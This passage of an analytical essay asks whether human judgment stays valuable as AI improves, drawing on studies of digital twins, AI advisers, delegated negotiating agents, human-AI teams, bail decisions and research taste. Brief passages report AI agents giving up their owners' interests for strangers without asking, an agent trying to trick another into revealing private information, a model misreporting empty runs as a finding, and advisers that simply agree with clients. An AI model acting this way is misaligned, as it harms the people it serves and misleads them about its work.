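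But a change in the right direction may still be too large or too small. Suppose a model lowers its recommendation from 4 to 3 because a patient dislikes side effects. The patient may have wanted to avoid only the harshest drug, or may have wanted no treatment beyond pain relief. To tell whether the change is the right size, researchers would need to know how much survival the patient would give up to avoid the side effects. Doctors' recommendations would be a useful comparison, but they may not be correct, because doctors often misjudge what patients want.

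The instructions given to a model can matter as much as the patient's statement. In the test, each model is told to act as an assistant that supports clinical decisions, while an insurer might tell it to avoid unnecessary spending. Suppose the first instruction leads a model to treat a missed disease as nine times as bad as an unnecessary diagnostic test, and the second as three times as bad. The risk thresholds for recommending the diagnostic test are then 10% and 25%. For a patient with a 15% risk, one model would recommend it and the other would not, although both predict the same risk. Neither the patient nor the doctor would notice the difference in instructions unless someone showed them the ratio.

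### Advice that changes what people value

Insurance is a simpler case in which people need help with a trade-off. In an experiment published in 2019 by Kate Bundorf, Maria Polyakova and Ming Tai-Seale, people chose health insurance plans with advice from an algorithm. The advice changed how much weight people gave to the plans' features, as well as informing them about what each plan offered.

Suppose one plan costs $300 a year less than another, but the more expensive one comes from an insurer the customer knows. A customer who values the familiar name at $400 will pay the extra $300. If the algorithm recommends the cheaper plan and the customer then values the name at only $100, they will switch because their payoffs have changed, even though the facts about the plans are the same.

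The algorithm may have helped the customer see that the name was worth little, or it may have replaced the customer's priorities with its own. The switch is consistent with both. It also adds a record of someone choosing the cheaper plan, so an algorithm that learns from such records will become more confident in the advice that helped produce them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Decision Making in Health Care*, Bundorf and Polyakova (2024) question whether AI can replace doctors' help with values. They consider two ways for a machine to advise a patient. The machine could recommend what satisfied similar people, but this assumes those people chose well, and if they had, they "wouldn't need anyone's advice". Or it could recommend what experts would choose, but this ignores the differences between patients that the advice was supposed to reflect.

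The objection to learning from similar people is overstated. A patient facing an operation for the first time could learn a lot from how others felt a year after having it, even if many of them chose badly. The objection to expert advice is more convincing, and it also applies to a doctor who gives every patient the same recommendation.

Bundorf and Polyakova conclude that AI will complement doctors who help patients work out what they want, as long as it remains poor at predicting preferences. Specialists who spend little time with patients are easier to replace. This fits the evidence from radiology, where the human contribution was mostly prediction, much of which a machine could already do.

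The evidence on surrogates gives less support to human judgment, since people who know a patient closely are often poor at predicting that patient's wishes. But a doctor with a conscious patient doesn't have to predict, because the doctor can describe what recovery is usually like, ask what the patient fears most, and notice when the answers conflict. A language model can hold that conversation too, so doctors will keep this work only if patients speak more openly or think more clearly with a person.

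## Language models that advise people and act for them

A language model that advises someone, or buys and negotiates for them, has to apply that person's trade-offs rather than the average person's. Researchers test how well models can do this by building digital twins, which are language models instructed to answer as a particular person would. Unlike a patient preference predictor, which covers one kind of decision, a digital twin should be able to handle any question.

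### How closely a model can copy one person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first large tests. An AI voice interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of attitudes, and played economic games for real money. The researchers gave a language model each person's interview and had it answer the same questions as that person would. Two weeks later the participants answered again, so that the researchers could measure how consistent people's own answers were.

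In the 2024 version, the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people repeated their own answers. The team has since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and tried other sources of information.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic details | 60.4% |
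| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best simulation now scores 92% by the 2024 measure (72.8 is 92% of 79.5), but giving everybody the most common answer would score 75%. A fairer summary is that the interview and survey answers closed two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own consistency. That is still a good result for a model that had never seen how anyone in the study answered those questions.

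The simulations did much worse at the economic games, which come closest to the trade-offs an adviser needs to know. In the dictator game, for example, a person decides how much of a sum of money to give someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude missed people's choices by 0.29 on average when it had the interview and survey answers, and by 0.27 when it had only demographic details. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28. People's own choices on the two occasions differed by 0.21 and had a correlation of 0.90, so there was a stable pattern to predict.

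The simulated choices were too close to the ones that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money is at stake. If so, a model could predict someone's opinions well and still misjudge what they would give up for other people.

### Weaker results on new questions

A group at Columbia University built digital twins from surveys instead of interviews. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the first twins built from these data were 71.7% accurate on questions they had not been given, or about 88% of people's consistency with their own earlier answers.

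In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury shopping to hiring by algorithm. They compared the people's answers with those of their twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, across 164 outcomes. Accuracy depends on how close the two answers are, so if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin's answer is 6, the twin is 83% accurate.

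| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 with no information about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic details | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 with all the person's earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The correlation measures how well the twins' answers rank people. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Given their full answers, it might predict 3 and 5. Both predictions are still off by one point, but they put the two people in the right order.

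Hundreds of personal answers therefore helped the model only a little in sorting people and added almost nothing to its accuracy. Its answers were also closer to those of GPT-4.1 with no personal information than to those of the people it was supposed to copy. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and a DeepSeek model, but their highest correlation, 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

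Claude Opus 5.5 did better on this point in the interview study. Given the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. The two projects used different models and different questions, so it is hard to tell which caused the difference, but I suspect it was mostly the questions. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten, whereas many of the Columbia studies used material that was new to everyone. The newer model's failure on the economic games also suggests this.

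### Right about the group, wrong about the person

A model can describe a group correctly and still be wrong about many of its members. Suppose 100 people of similar age and income are choosing a pension, and 60 want a safe one while 40 want a risky one. The table shows four models that might predict their choices.

| Model | People it says want the risky pension | People it gets right | Risky choosers it identifies |
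|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everybody the same answer | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Has the right proportions but guesses who is who | 40 | 52 | 16 |
| Has the right proportions and a correlation of 0.2 | 40 | 62 | 21 |
| Has the right proportions and a correlation of 0.6 | 40 | 81 | 30 |

A pension company deciding how many risky pensions to offer could use any of the last three models. An individual customer would be better off with the first model than the second, even though the first is completely wrong about the group's range of wishes. With the correlation found at Columbia, the third model is right about only two more people than the first, and it misses almost half of those who want the risky pension.

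Models can closely estimate what share of a population will give each answer, without any data on individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared a model small enough to run on a laptop with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. On opinion surveys, only about 6% of the simulated respondents for all three models would have had to change their answer to match the real distribution. This accuracy isn't guaranteed on unfamiliar questions. The average answers of the Columbia twins were about as accurate as those from a survey of eight to ten people.

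*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) looked for the same problem in personality questionnaires by checking people with unusually high or low scores separately. Most models' predictions stayed close to the population average, so their low average error didn't show that they had captured differences between individuals. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

Such errors may also affect some groups more than others. The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. With Claude Opus 5.5 and the richer interview data, the gaps by education and income were no larger than the differences in how consistently those groups answered. Richer information can therefore reduce this unfairness, but somebody has to provide it.

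### What people can tell a model about themselves

People may not have to provide much information about themselves. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy in predicting survey answers fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A fifth of the interview therefore gave about three quarters of the full interview's improvement over demographic details.

Written opinions can be especially informative. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 product descriptions and each user's past reviews, then compared its recommendations with those of collaborative filtering, a method that learns from many users' ratings and choices. On data from Amazon and the book site Goodreads, collaborative filtering needed around a million records to match GPT-5. Their explanation is that reviewers mention features that many products share, whereas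 a click records a single choice. A reader's complaint about slow plots, for example, is relevant to thousands of books. Combining both kinds of data worked best.

More information doesn't always help a model that can't identify what is relevant. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, on questions about products and prices from the Columbia dataset. The model was right 57.3% of the time with a person's full survey answers and 62.3% with a summary of the answers that mattered for the task.

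A short conversation leaves more room for error. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), company employees talked to Claude, Anthropic's model, for about five minutes about what they liked to read. An agent (a model that acts on someone's behalf) then ranked ten books for each of them. It put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as the person did, or about 27 of 45, while guessing would get 22 or 23. The agents then traded books for their owners. Anthropic found that they traded well, and that the results fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about their owners.

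This is a small example of the 2016 argument. Once agents can bargain easily, knowing what their owners want becomes more valuable. But the owners didn't need unusual skill to supply that knowledge, and a longer chat might have been enough.

### Moral advice

Good advice may change someone's mind, so an adviser doesn't have to predict what that person already thinks. On moral questions, researchers have therefore asked whether people think a model's reasoning is good, without checking whether it matches their own.

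In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and Fernandes (2024) had adults rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's higher on almost every dimension, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a later study in which people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of a sample of Americans and also above that of an expert ethicist.

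These ratings show that the models wrote persuasive moral arguments, but not that people would have been glad to follow them. Readers may also mark down an ethicist for giving an uncomfortable answer. The studies covered moral reasoning in general, but someone deciding whether to move an ageing parent into a care home needs advice that fits what they owe that parent and what they can bear.

The person still has to decide whether to accept the advice, and may decide for poor reasons. Aharoni and Fernandes worry that people will accept harmful guidance uncritically because it seems superior. In *The Moral Turing Test*, however, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) found that their 230 participants were less likely to agree with a moral assessment if they believed a machine had written it, even though they preferred language models' assessments overall. Labelling advice as machine-made may therefore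 make people more cautious without helping them tell good advice from bad.

The Columbia twins matched people's answers less closely on political questions and on questions where one answer looks more respectable, and they seemed biased towards the respectable one. An adviser that tries to predict its user's own moral views might therefore overestimate how generous the user's priorities are.

### Financial advice and agreeing too readily

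Financial advisers have to turn a client's attitude to risk into an amount of money. In a standard model, the best share of savings to hold in stocks is

w = r / (γs²),

where r is the extra return expected from stocks over a safe account, s is the volatility of stocks, and γ measures how much the client dislikes risk. If r is 4% and s is 20%, the best share is simply 1 / γ. A bold client with a γ of 2 should hold 50% in stocks, and a cautious one with a γ of 5 should hold 20%. Both answers use the same forecast.

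Holding a share w gives the client a yearly benefit of rw − γs²w² / 2, as a fraction of savings. This is the certain gain the client would find equally attractive. The table shows it for savings of $100,000.

| Share in stocks | Benefit to the bold client | Benefit to the cautious client |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $640 | $400 |
| 30% | $840 | $300 |
| 50% | $1,000 | −$500 |

An adviser who can't tell the two clients apart should recommend about 30% in stocks to both. Staying near the average, as digital twins tend to, is therefore sensible when an adviser knows too little about each client. Learning enough to tell them apart would gain the bold client $160 a year and the cautious one $100. A wrong guess can cost much more, since the cautious client would be better off with no stocks than with 50%.

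An assistant can ask clients how they feel about losses, but their answers may depend on when it asks. Suppose that after a good year for stocks, 80% of bold clients and 40% of cautious ones say that they don't mind losses. If the two types are equally common, a client who says this has a 67% chance of being bold. The best recommendation then rises only from 29% to 33%, whereas an assistant that simply agreed with the client would recommend 50%.

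Training on people's ratings would encourage this mistake if raters prefer answers that agree with them. The client would probably be pleased with the advice too, so a satisfaction score collected that day wouldn't reveal the problem. A rating collected after a bad year would be more informative.

The advice may also change the preference it is supposed to serve, as the algorithm's advice did in the health insurance experiment. To test for this in financial advice, researchers could randomly assign clients a recommendation to hold 20% or 50% in stocks, then ask them six months later how they feel about losses. If each group then favoured the recommendation it had received, the clients' approval would be weak evidence that the advice suited the preferences they had before receiving it.

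Clients therefore have more to do than approve a recommendation. Before they see any advice, they could state the largest loss they could live with, and then ask the model to explain any recommendation that risks more. This gives them something to compare the advice with, although the limit they set may be badly thought out.

### When agents buy and sell for people

Delegation goes further than advice because the model also makes the decision. Companies have begun to offer agents that do this to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* describes one, which has a waitlist for paying subscribers.

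Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested delegation with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The employees' agents, with $100 each, then traded for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market that was binding, and the employees exchanged the goods.

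Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, only for comparison. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

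The higher price for the bike gained the seller $27 at the buyer's expense. If both sides have the stronger model, such gains largely cancel out, and a person may need a better agent just to avoid ending up worse off. The extra deals, by contrast, can benefit both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply chains, similarly distinguishes between an agent creating value, handing it to the other side and destroying it, for example by accepting a bad contract. The paper adds that firms can use agents to bargain with suppliers they couldn't afford to negotiate with individually, which multiplies both gains and errors.

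The owners in Project Deal barely noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the two mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. People made about five deals each in the real market, so at these price differences a weaker agent would cost its owner perhaps $14. Many people may have cared more about which items they got. On larger purchases, the same kind of disadvantage could be serious and just as hard to notice, because the owner wouldn't know what a better agent could have obtained.

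### The owner's instructions or the model's strength

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference in Project Deal. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this was because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Buyers who did this didn't pay less. So what owners said about prices probably affected the results much more than what they said about tactics.

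In an experiment reported in *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), people wrote instructions for agents that bargained as buyers and sellers. The results depended on who had written the instructions, and varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. The paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own aims.

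The two findings are compatible. Imas and colleagues had people write their own instructions, so differences in skill could affect the results. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions. This probably removed some of the advantage of writing well and made differences between models easier to see. If interviews become the normal way to instruct an agent, machine fluency may matter less, and being able to afford the best model may matter more.

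Agents can also introduce priorities that their owners don't share. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research that found systematic biases in what AI agents buy, and other work in which they overspent. A bias in a popular model could shift sales across a whole market, whereas one shopper's odd habits affect only their household. Owners may not notice the bias, because each purchase can look reasonable.

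According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, some agents in the book experiment accepted books their owners ranked lower so that everyone would get one. Agents told to be ruthless did slightly better for their owners. Many owners might approve of the other agents' apparent generosity, especially among colleagues, but an agent that gives up its owner's interests for strangers has decided a trade-off between people. The authority argument implies that the owner should be asked first, or should at least know the rule the agent follows.

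Telling an agent more about oneself also has a drawback. The same report describes more than 180,000 negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents. In one, an agent tried to trick the other into revealing private information. For example, a buyer needs to tell their agent that they would pay up to $100 for a bike, but if the seller's agent gets this information, the price will probably be close to $100.

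### Correcting drafts or only consenting

People like to keep the final say, even when it leaves them worse off. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. In one game an AI suggested offers, in another it commented on offers the player had drafted, and in a third the player could let it act alone. The AI was Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three games.

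Among participants, 44% preferred the version that made suggestions and 19% preferred the one that acted alone. But groups gained significantly more in total only when players could let the AI act. With the other versions, people changed or ignored the AI's offers and went back to the kinds of trades people usually make. When some players delegated, those who didn't also gained, by 21.6%, because they received better offers.

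This is good evidence that people's corrections can make bargaining worse. However, the experiment gave every chip a fixed value, so the AI couldn't misunderstand what a player wanted. An AI often can misunderstand this outside the laboratory, as when an agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic was impressed that the agent had matched his taste so exactly, but he could easily have told it that he didn't need another.

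Whether to check an agent's decision depends on how likely it is to misread its owner, how much a misreading costs, and how much checking costs. Suppose an agent buys something unwanted in 5% of cases, which wastes the full price, and that checking costs the owner $2 in time and worse bargaining. Checking is worthwhile when

0.05 × price > $2,

or for purchases above $40. For a $12 item, the typical price in Project Deal, the owner should let the agent go ahead. For a $300 snowboard, the expected saving from checking is $15.

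Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* reports that when a task takes dozens of steps, users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval. Their authority over most of the steps is then only formal. The company's coding tool can instead show its whole plan at the start for the user to edit and approve. Anthropic finds that users usually most want to exercise judgment on the overall plan. 凤凰网 reports that the company has also been weighing how often agents should consult their owners during negotiations, and has explored having owners sign a document that sets out the task and the rules.

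Approving a plan gives owners a good chance to catch a misunderstanding about what they want. Someone who doesn't want a snowboard can cross out "buy a snowboard." But approval gives them almost no protection against a weak negotiator, because the same plan could end with the same bike selling for $38 or $65, depending on the model. Anthropic discovered that difference only because it ran the same market with two models, which an ordinary owner can't do. An independent tester could do it for them and publish the results.

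## Whether human judgment still improves results and earns more

The marginal product of human judgment is how much a person's contribution improves a decision, and its price is what employers pay for it. If Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb are right, cheap prediction should raise the marginal product. It will raise pay only if people with good judgment are also scarce, so pay is a weaker test of their theory than marginal product.

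### When people and AI decide together

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People did much better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, so the combination probably does worse than AI alone more often.

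Several papers from 2026 trace such results to how far people and machines make the same errors. Suppose a surveyor's estimates of house prices are typically off by 4% and an AI's by 3%, and neither set is too high or too low on average. The table shows the typical error from combining the two.

| Correlation between their errors | Best weight on the surveyor | Error with the best weights | Error with a simple average |
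|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 41% | 1.71% | 1.80% |
| 0 | 36% | 2.40% | 2.50% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 2.88% | 3.04% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 3.00% | 3.28% |

If the surveyor's errors are unrelated to the AI's, combining their judgments improves the result a lot, even though the surveyor is less accurate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best mix is barely better than the AI alone, and a simple average is slightly worse than the AI alone. At a correlation of 0.75, including the surveyor's judgment doesn't improve the result.

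The best weights depend on how accurate the AI is, which people often don't know. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that people who don't know this can still be sure of gaining from an AI that has at least some accuracy, as long as its errors don't tend to go the same way as their own. If the errors do tend to go the same way, people can be sure of gaining only when the AI is accurate enough, and their own estimates poor enough, to make up for the overlap. In data from forecasting and social science, the errors of people and language models did tend to go the same way. Asking the models to look for factors that others had missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

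Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model people who treat an AI's opinion as independent when it rests on the same evidence as their own, as radiologists did with chest X-rays. If the person and the AI share little evidence, the person gains from the AI's help until the AI is good enough to decide alone. If they share a moderate amount, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. If they share most of it, help is never the best arrangement, and the person should decide alone until the AI would do better alone. In all three cases the AI eventually does better alone, provided that it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. The last condition may not hold, because a hospital or bank could ask people for their evidence and have software combine it correctly.

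People can also help by correcting an AI's mistakes, but this gets harder as the AI improves. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse this by counting who is right when the two disagree. Suppose that in 100 cases an AI is right in 90 and a person in 75, with only the AI right in 20 and only the person right in five. If the person correctly overrules the AI in three of those five, the team does better than the AI alone only when the person wrongly overrules it in at most two of the 20. If a better AI leaves only one case in which the person alone is right, a single wrong override cancels the gain. In seven clinical datasets, Campagner and colleagues found that a strong AI could also discourage people from correcting it.

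Most of these studies ask questions that have a correct answer, so people mainly contributed predictions. The idea that machines would take over prediction was already part of the 2016 argument. Poor results from combining people and AI are therefore bad news for human experts, but they are only weak evidence about whether people are still needed to work out payoffs.

### Overrides in court

Court decisions depend on how much each outcome matters as well as how likely it is. Many American judges see an algorithm's estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and then make their own decision. A judge who overrides the algorithm may have information it didn't use, may be making a mistake, or may care about something it doesn't take into account.

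*Man and Machine*, a review of this research by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), describes two obstacles to telling these apart. The first, called the omitted payoff problem, is that judges have aims besides preventing crime, such as fitting the punishment to the offence. The second, called the selective label problem, is that nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

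In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied bail decisions in New York. They chose bail because the law there tells judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again, which leaves less room for other aims. The courts also assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. Researchers can therefore see how people behave after a lenient judge releases them, including people whom a strict judge would have jailed.

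Judges with different values should then set different risk thresholds for jail. A strict judge may jail everyone with a risk above 20% and a lenient one everyone above 50%, but both should jail the riskiest defendants first. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the New York judges instead released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%, and the additional people jailed by stricter judges came from the whole range of risk. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they often released high-risk people charged with something minor. The algorithm could in theory have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

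Researchers can find some of a judge's mistakes without knowing how the judge weighs a missed court date against needless jailing. Suppose two groups of defendants face the same charge, and a judge jails the group with a 40% risk of missing court but releases the group with a 60% risk. Jailing the first group makes sense only if a missed court date is at least 1.5 times as bad as jailing someone needlessly, and releasing the second makes sense only if it is at most two thirds as bad. Both can't be true, so the judge must be misjudging the risks. Rambachan (2024) looked for conflicts of this kind in the New York data and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

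This test needs an assumption about which facts may affect the payoffs. If the defendants with a 40% risk had faced charges of violence, the judge might reasonably have considered a second offence by one of them much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that we can't separate people's values from their mistakes from behaviour alone. The bail studies don't contradict this, because they take the assumption they need from the law, which sets out what judges should care about.

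*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult, while the worse ones tended to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of how they will behave. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only 62 judges, but it suggests that the good judges mostly contributed better predictions rather than different values.

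Overrides that express values are easier to find in sentencing, where judges have more aims. Virginia gave judges a risk score to help them decide which offenders could safely avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges departed from the recommendations partly because they cared about more than reoffending. Young people reoffend more often, so their youth raised their risk scores, but judges tended to be more lenient with them. Many people consider youth a reason for mercy, but the algorithm was not designed to account for that. Judges also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which looks much more like bias than a value anyone would defend.

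Even the leniency towards young people doesn't require a judge in every case. A legislature could have the algorithm set to allow a higher risk for offenders under 25, and the preference that judges now apply unevenly would then apply to all of them. The New York study also supports this. A model trained to copy the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it learned what they usually responded to and left out much of the noise.

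The results are less favourable to the algorithms that courts use, most of which are simple scores based on a few facts such as age and criminal record. In the first randomized trial of such a score, covering 1,891 cases, judges followed its recommendations about 70% of the time, but seeing them did not make the judges' errors less common. The algorithm alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. The judges therefore still improved on the algorithm, though the New York results suggest that a better one would have been harder to beat.

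### Designing what other people want

Businesses also have to judge what customers will enjoy, which people often call taste. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people judge this better than AI when AI does all the technical work.

They asked 296 Americans to design small computer games. Each person started from a plain game, such as a black-and-white version of Tetris, and told an AI coding agent how to improve it. Participants could try the result and ask for changes, up to three rounds in all. For comparison, a language model got a single instruction to make the same plain game more creative and fun, and sent one message to the same coding agent. The model couldn't test the game or ask for changes.

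Participants then said how much they would pay to play a game for at least a minute instead of the plain version, under rules that made honest answers the best strategy. On average they would pay $0.47 for a game the AI had designed and $0.37 for one that a person had directed. Human direction lowered the average value by 10 cents, even though the designers came from the same group as the buyers and could consult their own tastes.

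The researchers repeated the test with 180 game developers, graphic designers and other creative professionals. Buyers liked the professionals' games more than the amateurs' but less than the AI's, for which they would pay 0.16 standard deviations more. Buyers also rated the AI's games as more creative and more polished. The best human games did not stand out, although the human games came from hundreds of different people and the AI's came from one model given the same instruction every time.

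One reason may be that an AI can produce ideas with almost no effort. Its messages to the coding agent averaged 235 words each, while the professionals wrote a total of 89 words per game and the amateurs wrote 60. Some participants watched the AI design a game before they designed their last ones. Their games became more creative and polished, but buyers still preferred the AI's.

Both groups of designers expected to beat the AI, the amateurs by 9 cents and the professionals by 17. They changed their minds as soon as they read its idea, before playing the game. People can therefore recognise a better design without being able to produce it. No version of the experiment had a person choose the best of several AI designs or improve on one. Human judgment might still help with those tasks, and this would be cheap to test.

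Telling buyers who had designed each game made no significant difference to the AI's advantage, which was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. This gives little sign that buyers will pay more for human work because they value it for its own sake. Abel and Johnson found something similar with a short story in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. Readers rated the story lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but were willing to pay just as much to finish it.

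In an earlier study, Grieco and Charness (2025) found that human answers to open-ended creative tasks scored well above those of the GPT models they tested, while the models did better on tasks with tighter constraints. The models in the games experiment are more recent, so the difference in results may reflect progress in AI, but it could also come from the tasks. A game that someone plays for a minute has to please quickly, and Conlon and Schwardmann doubt how far their results apply to hit songs, books or scientific research.

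The experiment is still the most direct evidence against the idea that people will direct while machines carry out the work. Designers had to notice how a dull game could be improved (opportunity judgment) and estimate what others would pay for it (payoff judgment). The AI did better at the two combined. The buyers' preferences still determined what each game was worth, but nobody paid the buyers for them.

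### Choosing what to investigate

Scientists use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the last two on eight AI research problems. Each person or model tested described experiments, and a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, coded and ran them, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison.

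The score is the computing time the best human expert on a problem needs to reach a certain result, divided by the computing time a model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best attempts by 24 experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December 2025.

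The experts kept an advantage in interpreting results. The strongest ones began by measuring how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The experts showed no such advantage in novelty, since none of their solutions contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the 540 model solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified.

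Jaffe and Sherburn gave everyone in the main test a clear measure of success, but they also hid it from two models on four of the problems. Those models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress, and their scores fell by half or more. The drop could be due to chance because there were so few problems, and the experts were never tested without the measure. But it fits the results of other tests, in which people do better relative to models when nobody has defined success for them.

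In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. The human figure overstates how often researchers would agree about ordinary proposals, because these researchers had discussed their disagreements first and the test kept only preferences they held strongly.

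Models also differ from people in what they propose. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that human researchers in the same areas later published. The proposals matched human papers far more often on the problem than on how to solve it. This measure could penalise a model for a good idea that people had overlooked. But when experts rated the proposals without knowing their origin, they gave the lowest ratings to those that no human paper resembled, which suggests that most of these were weaker.

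AI models can fall far short of people when they have to invent and test an idea themselves. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the models' best attempts to devise a new training method achieved 15% of the gain from a recent method that humans had developed and the models hadn't seen.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning projects and designing charts. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found in October that the best models met 65% of the standards for an employee, and did worse on tasks that involve judgment. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that newer models still fell short and struggled to pick out the key findings from their research.

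Only some of these failures are failures of judgment. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) separates checking whether work is correct from deciding whether it is what we wanted. In Epoch's October test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as an important finding about those models, a factual error that better checking would fix. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, misjudged what mattered to readers. It crammed so much into a chart that they would have missed the point, even though it had seen many examples of Epoch's style.

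People therefore still add something in research, mostly where nobody has written down what a good result would be. It is less clear whether this will last. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on journals' past decisions to judge which ideas deserve pursuit. People who expect machines to learn judgment would recommend this method. It can teach a model what editors accept, but editors also reject good work.

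### Pay and hiring

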